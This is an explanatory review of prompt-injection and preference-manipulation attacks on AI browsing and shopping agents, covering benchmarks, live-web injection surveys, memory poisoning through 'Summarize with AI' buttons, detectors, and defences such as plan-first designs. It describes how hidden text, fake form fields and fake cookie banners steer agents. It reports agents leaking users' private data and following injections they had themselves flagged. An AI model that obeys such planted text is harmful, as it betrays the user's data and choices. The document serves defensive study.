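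The study is stronger evidence about the design of these browsers than about their resistance to attack. The researchers tested whether an agent would act on a page's instructions by asking it to do so, which a real victim would be unlikely to do. Atlas complied, and the agents in the other three products refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Google acknowledged the findings, and Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out.

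Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) then tested actual injections in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. In their benchmark, SOPBench, the agent handles private information on one site, such as an airline's, and then does a harmless task on another, such as commenting on a post. The attacker plants text on the second site to make the agent write the private information there. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

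The second site is a mock version of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms. The attacker writes posts or messages like any other user on the first four, and owns the form on Google Forms. The table adds up the published results for three set-ups, all with handwritten injections and models from 2026.

| Browser and model | Leaks through posts or messages | Leaks through the attacker's form |
|---|---|---|
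| ChatGPT Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 70 of 120 runs | 29 of 30 runs |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 of 120 runs | 28 of 30 runs |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 of 120 runs | 30 of 30 runs |

Attackers who could only post on a page they didn't own still got the data more than half the time. Those who owned the page succeeded more often, but part of the difference may come from the type of page, since people expect to enter personal details in a form. The rates apply to cases where the user takes the agent straight from a private page to the attacker's text, and the attacker has written that text to fit the page and the data.

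Wang and colleagues also found a leak that needs no attacker. They tested BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, on a page that embedded another site's page containing private information. When the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box, the agent copied private data into the box every time. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection, so the planted text fairly clearly caused the leaks in the main test.

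Commenters and advertisers can therefore reach an agent with little more access than a seller has, but steering needs less from the agent. The seller's listing is part of what the user sent the agent to read, and the user has already authorised buying a speaker. A commenter has to write where the agent will look, then get it to do something the user didn't ask for. The agent must also be logged in or hold something worth stealing. An agent with no passwords or private data has little to leak, but a seller can still influence what it recommends.

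### What people have planted on live websites

Planting instructions takes little access, but Khodayari and colleagues found that real examples were rare as a share of the web. In the October 2025 crawl, 9,676 of 1.2 billion addresses contained a confirmed injection, or about eight per million.

Commenters had planted text on 81 of the 285 affected sites, or 28%, and people who supplied other content, such as job ads, had done so on 25. Outsiders were therefore responsible on more than a third of the sites, and operators on the remaining 179. Commenters' share of these injections was only 1.8%, but that understates their importance because a site operator can repeat one line on thousands of pages.

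The researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. They then sorted the injections by apparent aim, though some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil an AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
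| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of the injections that aimed to spoil output were instructions to produce things like random numbers, which would annoy a scraper's operator but wouldn't steal a shopper's money. Attempts to improve a reputation were more than 100 times as common as attempts to extract secrets. The reputation attempts included 1,040 promotions of products or other content, 542 demands for citation and 502 requests for positive reviews. All the demands for citation came from just two sites.

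This supports the view that steering appeals to more people than theft, but the study can't show how common either is. The search overlooked listings that only praise a product, and it would have missed anything on pages that require a login and any thief who shows the malicious text only to AI agents.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to people. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page. Browsers don't display these headers, so an agent that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree wouldn't normally receive them. Injected text in the page was most often hidden by giving it nearly the same colour as the background. In other cases it was covered by another element or placed outside the visible area.

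Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and almost all of them were instructions for the model to abandon its current task. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

Google also searched Common Crawl, the public archive that Khodayari and colleagues used, and found that many matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. It used Gemini and human reviewers to help remove these. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining matches included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw few advanced attacks and no sign that criminals were using published research at scale. However, Khodayari and colleagues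 cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Security companies have reported more serious cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes injections meant to obtain payments, destroy data or promote a phishing site that imitated a betting company. It ranks them by how much harm they would do if they worked. Steering is of medium severity when the text pushes a job candidate or demands good reviews, but of high severity, the same level as unauthorised payments, when it promotes a phishing site.

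In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page tried to get AI systems that check adverts to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked. An advertiser who wants to attack shopping agents may have to get past such a system, which may itself be open to injection.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

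The best evidence that ordinary businesses plant text to bias AI recommendations comes from Microsoft (2026), which calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

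The manipulation usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request the visitor expects, for a summary of the page, and a second request to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that keeps memories between conversations may store this as the visitor's preference and apply it to later questions. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to remember.

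A company needs very little access to do this. It only has to edit its own website and get one click from a visitor, and it doesn't have to appear in a shop's results. Free tools add the buttons to a site, and their makers market the tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

The method also has an advantage over most prompt injections because its prompt arrives in the user's own message box, where a model trained to distrust web pages has no obvious reason to distrust it.

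A stored preference can also affect more decisions than a listing can. The speaker seller influences an agent only while it is viewing that listing, whereas a memory stays with the user from one shop to the next. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which a button on a blog adds an instruction to a finance chief's assistant to favour a cloud supplier. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Biased advice on a purchase that large could cost one customer as much as a serious theft.

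Recommendation poisoning could also help attackers who want to take over an agent. Many of the websites Microsoft identified have comment sections or forums. An assistant told to treat one of these sites as authoritative might give more weight to what strangers post there, so the company behind the site could unintentionally make its visitors easier to attack.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figure for how often an assistant stored a request or changed a recommendation. The effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The researchers looked at links in emails, so the count of 31 companies doesn't show how common the practice is on the web.

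Information from a page can also influence later answers without a button or an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet could carry information from one site to another through their chat history. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list animals that a fictional Alice had said she liked on several test pages.

A malicious page could add a false entry to such a list. The researchers suggest that a phishing page might add a false phone number for a bank in the same way. The agent might recognise the page as fake but later forget where the number came from and give it to the user. They didn't test that case, but when they asked ChatGPT in a simpler test to remember which tab was which, it sometimes answered with details from pages it had visited earlier.

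## How well each kind of attack can be detected

A person looking at the page may notice an attack, software may flag it before the agent acts, or the user may find out afterwards. An attack that is easy to detect in one of these ways can be very hard to detect in another. For example, the pop-ups of 2024 would look suspicious to most people, but detectors that read only a page's text caught about 1% of them.

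### What a person would notice

Visitors to a page can see forum posts, pop-ups and boastful listings, but not hidden text or false form fields. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on live websites were invisible to visitors. A listing optimised with Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS) is fully visible but looks like any other listing. Jiang and colleagues call its changes imperceptible to people, but their main experiments did not test this with people. The claim relies on limits that keep changes to the photo small and preserve the description's meaning.

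People can also see a manipulation without recognising it as one. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns (designs that push visitors towards choices they might not otherwise make) to websites that 29 participants then used. Afterwards, an interviewer asked them whether anything had seemed unusual and why there had been so many pop-ups and promotional offers. Only four had suspected that the researchers were responsible. The participants were using the sites themselves, whereas someone who delegates a purchase to an agent may never see the page. Visibility therefore matters mainly because a moderator or another visitor might report the attack.

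### Twelve detectors and six attacks

Liu and colleagues built WAInjectBench to compare detectors on attacks against web agents. It contains 991 malicious texts and 2,022 malicious images from six attacks, along with 2,707 harmless texts and 948 harmless images of similar kinds. Two people read the malicious texts and marked those that contained an explicit instruction to the agent.

Five of the 12 detectors read text and five read images. The other two each combine the five detectors of one type and flag an input if any of the five does. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether a text contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. DataSentinel runs the same test with a model that its developers trained against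 a simulated attacker. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples, none of which came from attacks on web agents.

The table shows the true positive rate, the share of malicious items that a detector flags. The text column gives the best result from any detector, including the combined one. The image column gives GPT-4o's result on screenshots.

| Attack | Explicit instruction? | Best text detector | GPT-4o on screenshots |
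|---|---|---|---|
| False form fields (EIA) | Yes | 100% | 78% |
| False form fields (EIA) | No | 0% | – |
| VPI-Bench pop-ups | Yes | 98% | 94%, with messages |
| VPI-Bench emails and chat messages | Yes | 71% | 94%, with pop-ups |
| Forum posts and code issues (WASP) | Yes | 61% | 93% |
| Altered photos (VWA-Adv), read through captions | Yes | 40% | 0%, both kinds |
| Altered photos (VWA-Adv), read through captions | No | 8% | 0%, both kinds |
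| The 2024 pop-ups | Yes | 1% | 75% |
| Altered page pixels (WebInject) | – | – | 0% |

Text detectors depend heavily on explicit instructions, which some attacks don't contain. An EIA field only has a label marking it as the right place for an address, and a VWA-Adv caption might only give a false price. The 2024 pop-ups do contain a command, but Liu and colleagues think the words around it hide it from text detectors. In a screenshot, the same pop-up is a conspicuous box over the page, which probably explains why GPT-4o did so much better with images.

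GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 0.3% of clean screenshots. The combined image detector caught more attacks, including 13% of WebInject's screenshots, but also flagged 17% of clean ones. Because it flagged clean screenshots slightly more often than WebInject's, its alarms were useless as evidence of that attack. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree eliminated false alarms but cut the average true positive rate to 6% for text and 1% for images.

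Training helped a text classifier detect only the kind of attack it was trained on. After training on half of the WASP samples, it caught 90% of the rest and none of the samples from any other attack. Liu and colleagues rewrote WASP's texts by hand, without any optimisation, keeping the attacker's aim but removing the explicit instructions. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. Their main results list a rate of 61% on the original texts, which would make the drop about two fifths instead of half.

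### Detectors built for whole web pages

WAInjectBench mostly tests short passages, but a deployed detector has to find one bad sentence in a long page full of menus, buttons and legitimate instructions. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 14,719 such pages, about half of them malicious. The paper's detector splits each page into chunks and flags the page if it flags any chunk. It caught 84% of the malicious pages, and 98% of the pages it flagged were malicious. GPT-5 caught about 80%, depending on its settings, and Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 models caught 21% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also caught at least 80%, but it refused to classify up to 669 of the 3,680 test pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag.

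Across more than 20 models, wording again made a large difference. Balanced accuracy was 85% for explicit commands and 75% for instructions disguised as routine business text. This measure averages the share of malicious pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed, so guessing scores 50%. Models were also better at finding instructions in hidden parts of a page's code, where people are least able to see them, than in visible sentences rewritten to fit the page.

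*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a larger benchmark with 32,187 injections from live websites and 6,488 from the earlier benchmark. Each attacked page has a matching page without the injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the 16 general models and commercial detectors tested, but it flagged about 14% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4% but missed around a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the researchers trained on other pages from the same collection, caught 98% of attacks in HTML and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. On accessibility trees, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

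These results probably overstate how well detectors work. The collection includes a page from the live web only if a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases flagged it and other models then voted that it contained an injection. Attacks that no model recognises are therefore missing. About 96% of the injections use explicit wording, and only 65 of the 38,675 aim to manipulate rankings or reviews.

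Models also sometimes follow injections that they can flag. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

Detectors are also less effective against an attacker who can revise the text. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 95% of pages with the original injections when it protected an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But when the attacker had up to 64 tries per task, attacks succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

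High scores on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 small detectors on the data that an agent's tools return, such as bookings and bank records. With each detector's threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of injections in a benchmark whose material it had trained on, but 2% in another. At its normal threshold, it classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. Its false alarms would have stopped 60% of the harmless tasks. Small detectors don't inherently have this problem, since Horizon-Labs, which was trained on data of the kind agents receive, caught 82% and 100% of injections on two agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. However, the tests used fixed attacks in simulated settings.

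### Why most alarms would be false

A false positive rate of 2.5% sounds low, but a detector checks many pieces of text on every page. The combined text detector in WAInjectBench wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and code issues, and the pages they came from had 6.7 of these on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless page is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 0.155$$

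or 15.5%. In practice, errors may cluster on certain pages, which would lower the figure.

Now assume that one page in 1,000 is malicious and that the detector catches 61% of these, as it did with WASP's texts. Among 100,000 pages, it correctly flags 61 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flags about 15,500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.61}{0.001 \times 0.61 + 0.999 \times 0.155} \approx 0.004$$

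or about one in 255. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise only one real alarm in about 156 if it had the same false positive rate.

The next table shows this calculation for other detectors. Some rates are calculated from published accuracy scores, and BrowseSafe's come from a different set of pages from the rest.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Alarms that are real, if 1 page in 1,000 is malicious |
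|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe (2025) | 84% | 1.7% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 97% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 80% | 4.0% | 2% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98% | 1.35% | 7% |

On its own benchmark, where half the pages were malicious, 98% of BrowseSafe's alarms were correct. If only one page in 1,000 were malicious, about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and the true rate depends on which pages the agent visits. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections at only about eight web addresses per million, although their search would have missed many kinds of injection. At that rate, only about one in 1,700 of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would be real. Injections could be far more common on a forum that attackers have targeted.

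Over about a year, Chen and colleagues used a classifier and a deliberately broad list of phrases to flag possible injections in 1.09 million different pages that a commercial agent had read. The models that checked these pages confirmed an injection in 5.3% of them.

Much lower false positive rates are possible. *WARD* (2026) reports that its 2-billion-parameter detector raised false alarms on 0.25% of the steps that GPT-4o agents took on WebArena's tasks, compared with 7% to 13% for two versions of a rival detector. If each step counts as a page and the detector catches every attack, about 29% of its alarms would be real. But the same detector missed nearly all of the ordinary-looking sign-in and permission notices, and retraining it on them made it flag many harmless pop-ups.

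### Finding one manipulated listing among eight

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could spot their edited listings. They showed pages of eight items to GPT-4.1, told it that one item had been manipulated, and asked which one. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What the seller changed | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Description, by CPS | 18.5% |
| Photo, by CPS | 20% |
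| Description and photo, by CPS | 26% |
| Name, by adding a superlative (MPMA) | 97% |
| Description, by adding a superlative (MPMA) | 98% |

GPT-4.1 had some ability to spot the full CPS attack, choosing the edited listing about two and a half times as often as the average honest one. But it picked an honest seller's listing in 74% of cases, even though it had been told that a seller on the page had cheated.

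Without that hint, a detector also has to decide whether a page contains a manipulated item at all. The test doesn't measure this, since every page had one and GPT-4.1 had to name an item. A shop that used the same method on all its pages would accuse an honest seller on every clean page. If one page in 100 had an edited listing, only 0.26% of the accusations would be correct. A usable detector would have to be able to answer "none", and the false positive rate of such a detector is unknown.

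The same caution applies to the 98% result for superlatives. A listing described as the best stands out among seven plain ones when the model has been told that one of the eight is suspect. But many honest sellers also use superlatives, so a detector that flagged every one would raise many false alarms.

Jiang and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on detection because the hint makes the task easier. That is reasonable for GPT-4.1 working from a single page, but GPT-4.1 also wrote the edits, and another model might find them less natural. A shop can also compare a listing with its earlier versions, which the test did not provide, and see that a seller has replaced a photo with one that looks identical but has different pixels. Ordinary recompression also changes pixels, so such a replacement would justify a closer look but would not prove manipulation.

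### Content with nothing to flag

An injection detector looks for text that tries to command the agent, but steering often involves no such text. In the CAVEAT marketplaces of Li and colleagues, a detector checking each sentence would find accurate prices, genuine discounts and real products. The slant comes from how these are arranged, which is weak evidence of manipulation because honest shops also have to put something first.

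A detector for biased language would have similar trouble. The irrelevant reviews that Zheng and colleagues tested helped the wrong product even when they criticised it, so filtering out flattery would leave much of the effect in place. Optimised wording can also be accurate, as in work cited by Wang where appealing tool descriptions drew models to malicious tools despite warnings in the prompt.

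Giving the detector the user's request doesn't necessarily help. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a general model received the request and judged whether a text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught more than 60% of attacks hidden in code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tested only one version of the judge's instructions, and a broader question might have caught more. But a reworded speaker listing would pass this test because the user did ask the agent to buy a speaker.

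### What the user can tell afterwards

A takeover often leaves evidence, such as a changed email address, a sent message or an unexpected payment. But the user has to look for it, because the agent may also have completed the user's task. When Chen and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard switched on, 194 attacks changed something in the test environment, such as a file or a message, and in 182 of these the agent also completed the user's task. Leaks can be harder to discover, since the stolen data may appear only in a form on the attacker's site. A log of everything the agent typed, and where, would help reveal them.

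A log is much less useful for detecting steering, because it would only show the agent buying a suitable speaker, as asked. Even a company that could see thousands of purchases would learn only that its agent strongly favoured one speaker, which might be the best one.

### Repeating the choice

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one thing and asking the agent to choose again. Buecheler and colleagues did this to measure sales claims, and someone who suspects the speaker listing could adapt their method:

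1. Run the agent many times on the page, shuffling the eight listings each time.
2. Replace the suspect description with a plain one that states the same facts, and repeat the runs.
3. Restore the description, replace the photo with a new one of the same speaker, and repeat them again.

If the agent chooses the speaker in every version, it probably prefers the product for its features or price. If it chooses the speaker less often when only the wording changes, the wording was influencing the choice.

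The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Let $p_1$ be the selection rate with the suspect description and $p_0$ the rate with the plain one. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

runs. If the rewording raised the rate from 12.5% to 71%, about ten runs of each version would be enough. If it raised the rate only to 20%, the test would need about 375 of each. That is impractical for someone buying one speaker, but a shop or an agent's developer could do it for popular products. They would need a stricter threshold if they tested many listings, because testing eight honest ones at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

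A similar test could reveal steering by a platform. The tester would sort the results by the user's criteria, show the full price from the start, and see whether the agent still bought the same product.

JailGuard, one of the image detectors in WAInjectBench, already uses a version of this idea. It makes several altered copies of an image, has a model describe each, and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. It caught only 7% of the malicious images and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. However, the descriptions came from MiniGPT-4, an older open model, and an image tuned to influence one agent's choice may not change how a different model describes it. Testing the agent's own choices avoids that problem. The test should also use a new photo, since some malicious images keep much of their effect after compression or blurring.

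Buecheler and colleagues cite evidence that changing a price in a prompt can alter what a model infers about facts the prompt leaves out, including rivals' prices. The plain description should therefore contain every relevant fact in the original. Buecheler and colleagues also cite a finding that preference manipulation works better when its wording overlaps with the user's request, so a test with a single request could miss an effect that appears with another.

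A positive result shows that the wording changed the agent's choice, but not that the seller did anything wrong, since a clear, honest description can also win sales from a vague one. The shop would still have to decide whether the wording helped the agent apply the user's criteria or led it to ignore them.

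## Defences, and which attacks they leave open

Some defences try to detect attacks on the page. Others train the model to resist them, limit what the agent can do, or make it plan before it reads untrusted content. Most of these are meant to stop attackers from taking control of the agent. The remedies for preference manipulation are simpler, but researchers have tested few of them.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

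Developers train models against prompt injection by attacking them repeatedly and rewarding them for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. ITPro reports that the company has also given its Atlas browser a model trained against attacks, along with a "rapid response loop" for finding and fixing new flaws.

The table below draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both date from September, and both companies released newer models in November (Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra). The figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model older than Gemini 4, comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark uses attacks from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people tried to hijack leading models.

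| Test | Model | Source of the attacks | Attempts allowed | Success rate per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Developed on Claude Opus 4.7, then reused | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Anthropic, browser | Fable 5.1, auto mode | Same | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Anthropic, desktop | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Automated attacker that practised on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios |
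| Gray Swan, desktop | Fable 5.1 | Fixed, from competitions | 15 | – | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, desktop, coding and other tools | Fable 5.1 | Fixed, from competitions | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan, desktop, coding and other tools | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed, from competitions | 15 | – | 9.2% |
| OpenAI, several kinds of content | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | – | 0.21% | – |

Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, scans incoming content for injections and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. No attack got past it in the browser test, but the test had only 110 scenarios, so the true share of scenarios an attacker could break might be as high as 2.7%. The attacks were also developed on an older model and were not designed to get past auto mode.

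Most of Fable 5.1's failures without auto mode happened after a safety filter passed the session to an older model, which it does when it suspects a request involves hacking or biological weapons. This happened in 16% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 120 attempts and followed the injection in 20 of them, while Fable 5.1 followed it in eight of about 920. The scenarios that trigger the filter may also be easier to attack, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

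Desktop results have improved greatly this year. VentureBeat reported in February that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The equivalent figures for Fable 5.1 are 0.07% and 14%, although the attacker and scenarios may have changed between the tests. The most capable model isn't always the most resistant. The less capable Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection in only 0.28% of browser attempts.

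In OpenAI's test, the average success rate of prompt injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The test covers more than web pages, and the average doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker gets through at least once. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists other attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these rates are not the probability of a breach in real use.

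### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Developers often test a defence on attacks written before it existed, but an attacker who knows about the defence will look for what it misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences.

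In Anthropic's coding tests, the results depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Scanning for injections lowered that rate to 18.21%, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

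Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. It argues that real attackers don't know how a customer has set up the agent, and that they risk being detected each time they try. This is a good argument for a company's private coding system, but a weaker one for a shopping agent that anyone can subscribe to, since an attacker can rehearse on their own account and their own copy of a shop.

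The newest browser test is less demanding in this respect than the one Anthropic ran when it launched an earlier version of its Chrome extension. That test used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The auto mode result is therefore good evidence of protection against known attacks, but it doesn't show how well the system would resist an attacker who had studied it.

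### What training does about steering

Training agents to ignore injected instructions can help when a seller hides a command to recommend its camera, but a listing that contains only facts and praise has no instruction to ignore. The published injection rates don't measure how often such listings sway an agent. Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, counts harms such as data leaks, deleted files and unintended payments.

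Low susceptibility to injection didn't protect Claude Opus 5 from a persuasive falsehood. Without safeguards, the model followed planted instructions in 2.09% of attempts in Anthropic's browser tests. But when Louck and colleagues added one false statement about a rival software package, it chose the attacker's package in 43 of 72 trials. The tasks were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

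A developer could instead train a model to choose consistently, by showing it the same products described in different words and rewarding it for picking the same one. No published test of this on shopping agents appears to exist. The training would also be hard to do well, because some changes in wording give the buyer real information.

### Checking actions and asking the user

An action check compares the agent's next action with the user's request, without considering the page's content. If the user asked for a speaker and the agent is about to download a program, the mismatch is obvious however persuasive the page was. Anthropic's auto mode combines such a check with scanning, so an attack has to get past both.

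Let $A(u)$ be the set of actions that fit the user's request $u$. A takeover usually requires an action outside this set, which the check can block. For a request to buy a Bluetooth speaker from a page with eight suitable ones, the set includes

$$\{\text{buy}_1, \text{buy}_2, \dots, \text{buy}_8\} \subset A(u)$$

Preference manipulation makes one of these purchases more likely and the others less likely. All of them pass the check, so the check can't detect a steered choice. It could do so only if the user's request ruled out the steered product, for example by setting a spending limit below its price.

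Some takeovers also stay inside the set or close to it. In the StakeBench tests, planted text asking for a different product of the same type worked far more often than text asking for something other than a purchase. A fake sign-in page is also hard to catch, because buying something often requires signing in. A stricter check would catch more of these attacks but would interrupt more legitimate tasks. DeAction, the action check tested on the ordinary-looking pop-ups, already interrupted legitimate tasks on harmless pages.

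Asking the user to confirm important actions has the same strengths and weaknesses. Most people would refuse a request to change their account's email address while shopping for a speaker. But a request to confirm a $49 speaker looks fine, because it is the right kind of product at a reasonable price. Users could notice a better speaker only if the request also showed the other seven.

Confirmation also takes time the user hoped to save, and people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. Fixed limits avoid some of that. A shop account with no stored card can't lose money directly, and a spending limit caps the cost of a bad purchase. But a $60 limit doesn't protect a user who pays $55 for a speaker when an equally good one costs $40.

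### Fixing the plan before reading the page

A web agent normally decides each step after reading the latest page, so planted text can influence every decision. An alternative is to write the whole plan first, as in CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program. A second model reads untrusted content while the program runs, but it can only return values such as a date or a name, and can't add steps to the program.

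This is difficult on a computer screen because its contents aren't known in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by having the planner prepare for many possibilities. The plan might check whether a cookie banner is visible, close it if so, and otherwise go straight to the search box. The model that reads the screen performs these checks and supplies the coordinates for each click. An average plan has 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its steps are fallbacks that don't run.

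The design prevents text on a page from introducing a new instruction. If the plan for buying a speaker has no step for changing an email address, a forum post can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack, so rewording the post won't help the attacker.

Fixing the plan makes the agent much less capable. Without a fixed plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 109 of the OSWorld desktop tasks that software could score. With one, it solved 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance is based on five attempts, and assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. On the first attempt, the design retained 28%. The difference matters for shopping, where a failed attempt may already have bought the wrong thing. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended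 agent.

### Steering a fixed plan

The attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, without adding any instructions to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering. In their demonstration, an advert contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes closing cookie banners, so the reading model finds the fake one and returns its coordinates, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site.

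The researchers tried two extra checks. The first compared the model's answer with the page's code. It blocked simple image adverts, which sat in a frame labelled "Advertisement", but failed when a more flexible advert format let the attacker replace that frame with one labelled as a cookie notice. The second used independent models to review the answer. It could not easily distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without interfering with ordinary tasks, and it missed adverts with altered pixels. Adding this second check raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

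These attacks rely on the attacker knowing the user's task and roughly predicting the plan. This is difficult for a long, unusual task, but almost any plan for browsing the web will include closing cookie banners. The researchers suggest that advertisers could use such attacks to send agents to their own product pages, which would make Branch Steering a form of preference manipulation.

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design called compile-and-execute. The agent also writes the program first, but uses named operations such as "search products" and "add to cart" instead of clicks. These operations don't look for buttons, so a fake button can't redirect them. The program must also be complete before any product reviews arrive, because an agent that reads reviews and then chooses its next operation can still follow an instruction in a review.

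The researchers judged that all the tasks in WebArena would suit this design, and that 81% would need no language model while the program ran. They analysed the tasks but did not test a working agent, and they assumed that every site offered a complete and trustworthy set of operations, which most sites lack. Someone would have to build these operations for each site and update them when the site changed. Tasks that depend on open-ended exploration would still need an agent that decides as it goes.

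Suppose such an agent has this program for buying a speaker:

1. Search the shop for Bluetooth speakers and keep those under $60.
2. Have a model read the remaining listings and return the best and second best.
3. Have a model read the reviews of the best one and report whether they describe a serious fault.
4. If they do, put the second best in the cart. Otherwise, put the best in the cart.

A review with instructions to change the user's email address has no effect, since none of the four steps can do that. A $2,000 speaker can't be chosen either, because ordinary code applies the price limit. But a seller can change the answer in step 2 by rewording a listing. A rival can change the answer in step 3 by posting a false complaint about the battery, which sends the program down the other branch. In both cases the program still runs as written. Even an explicit instruction to choose a certain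 speaker might work in step 2, though the attacker could at most sell a speaker under $60.

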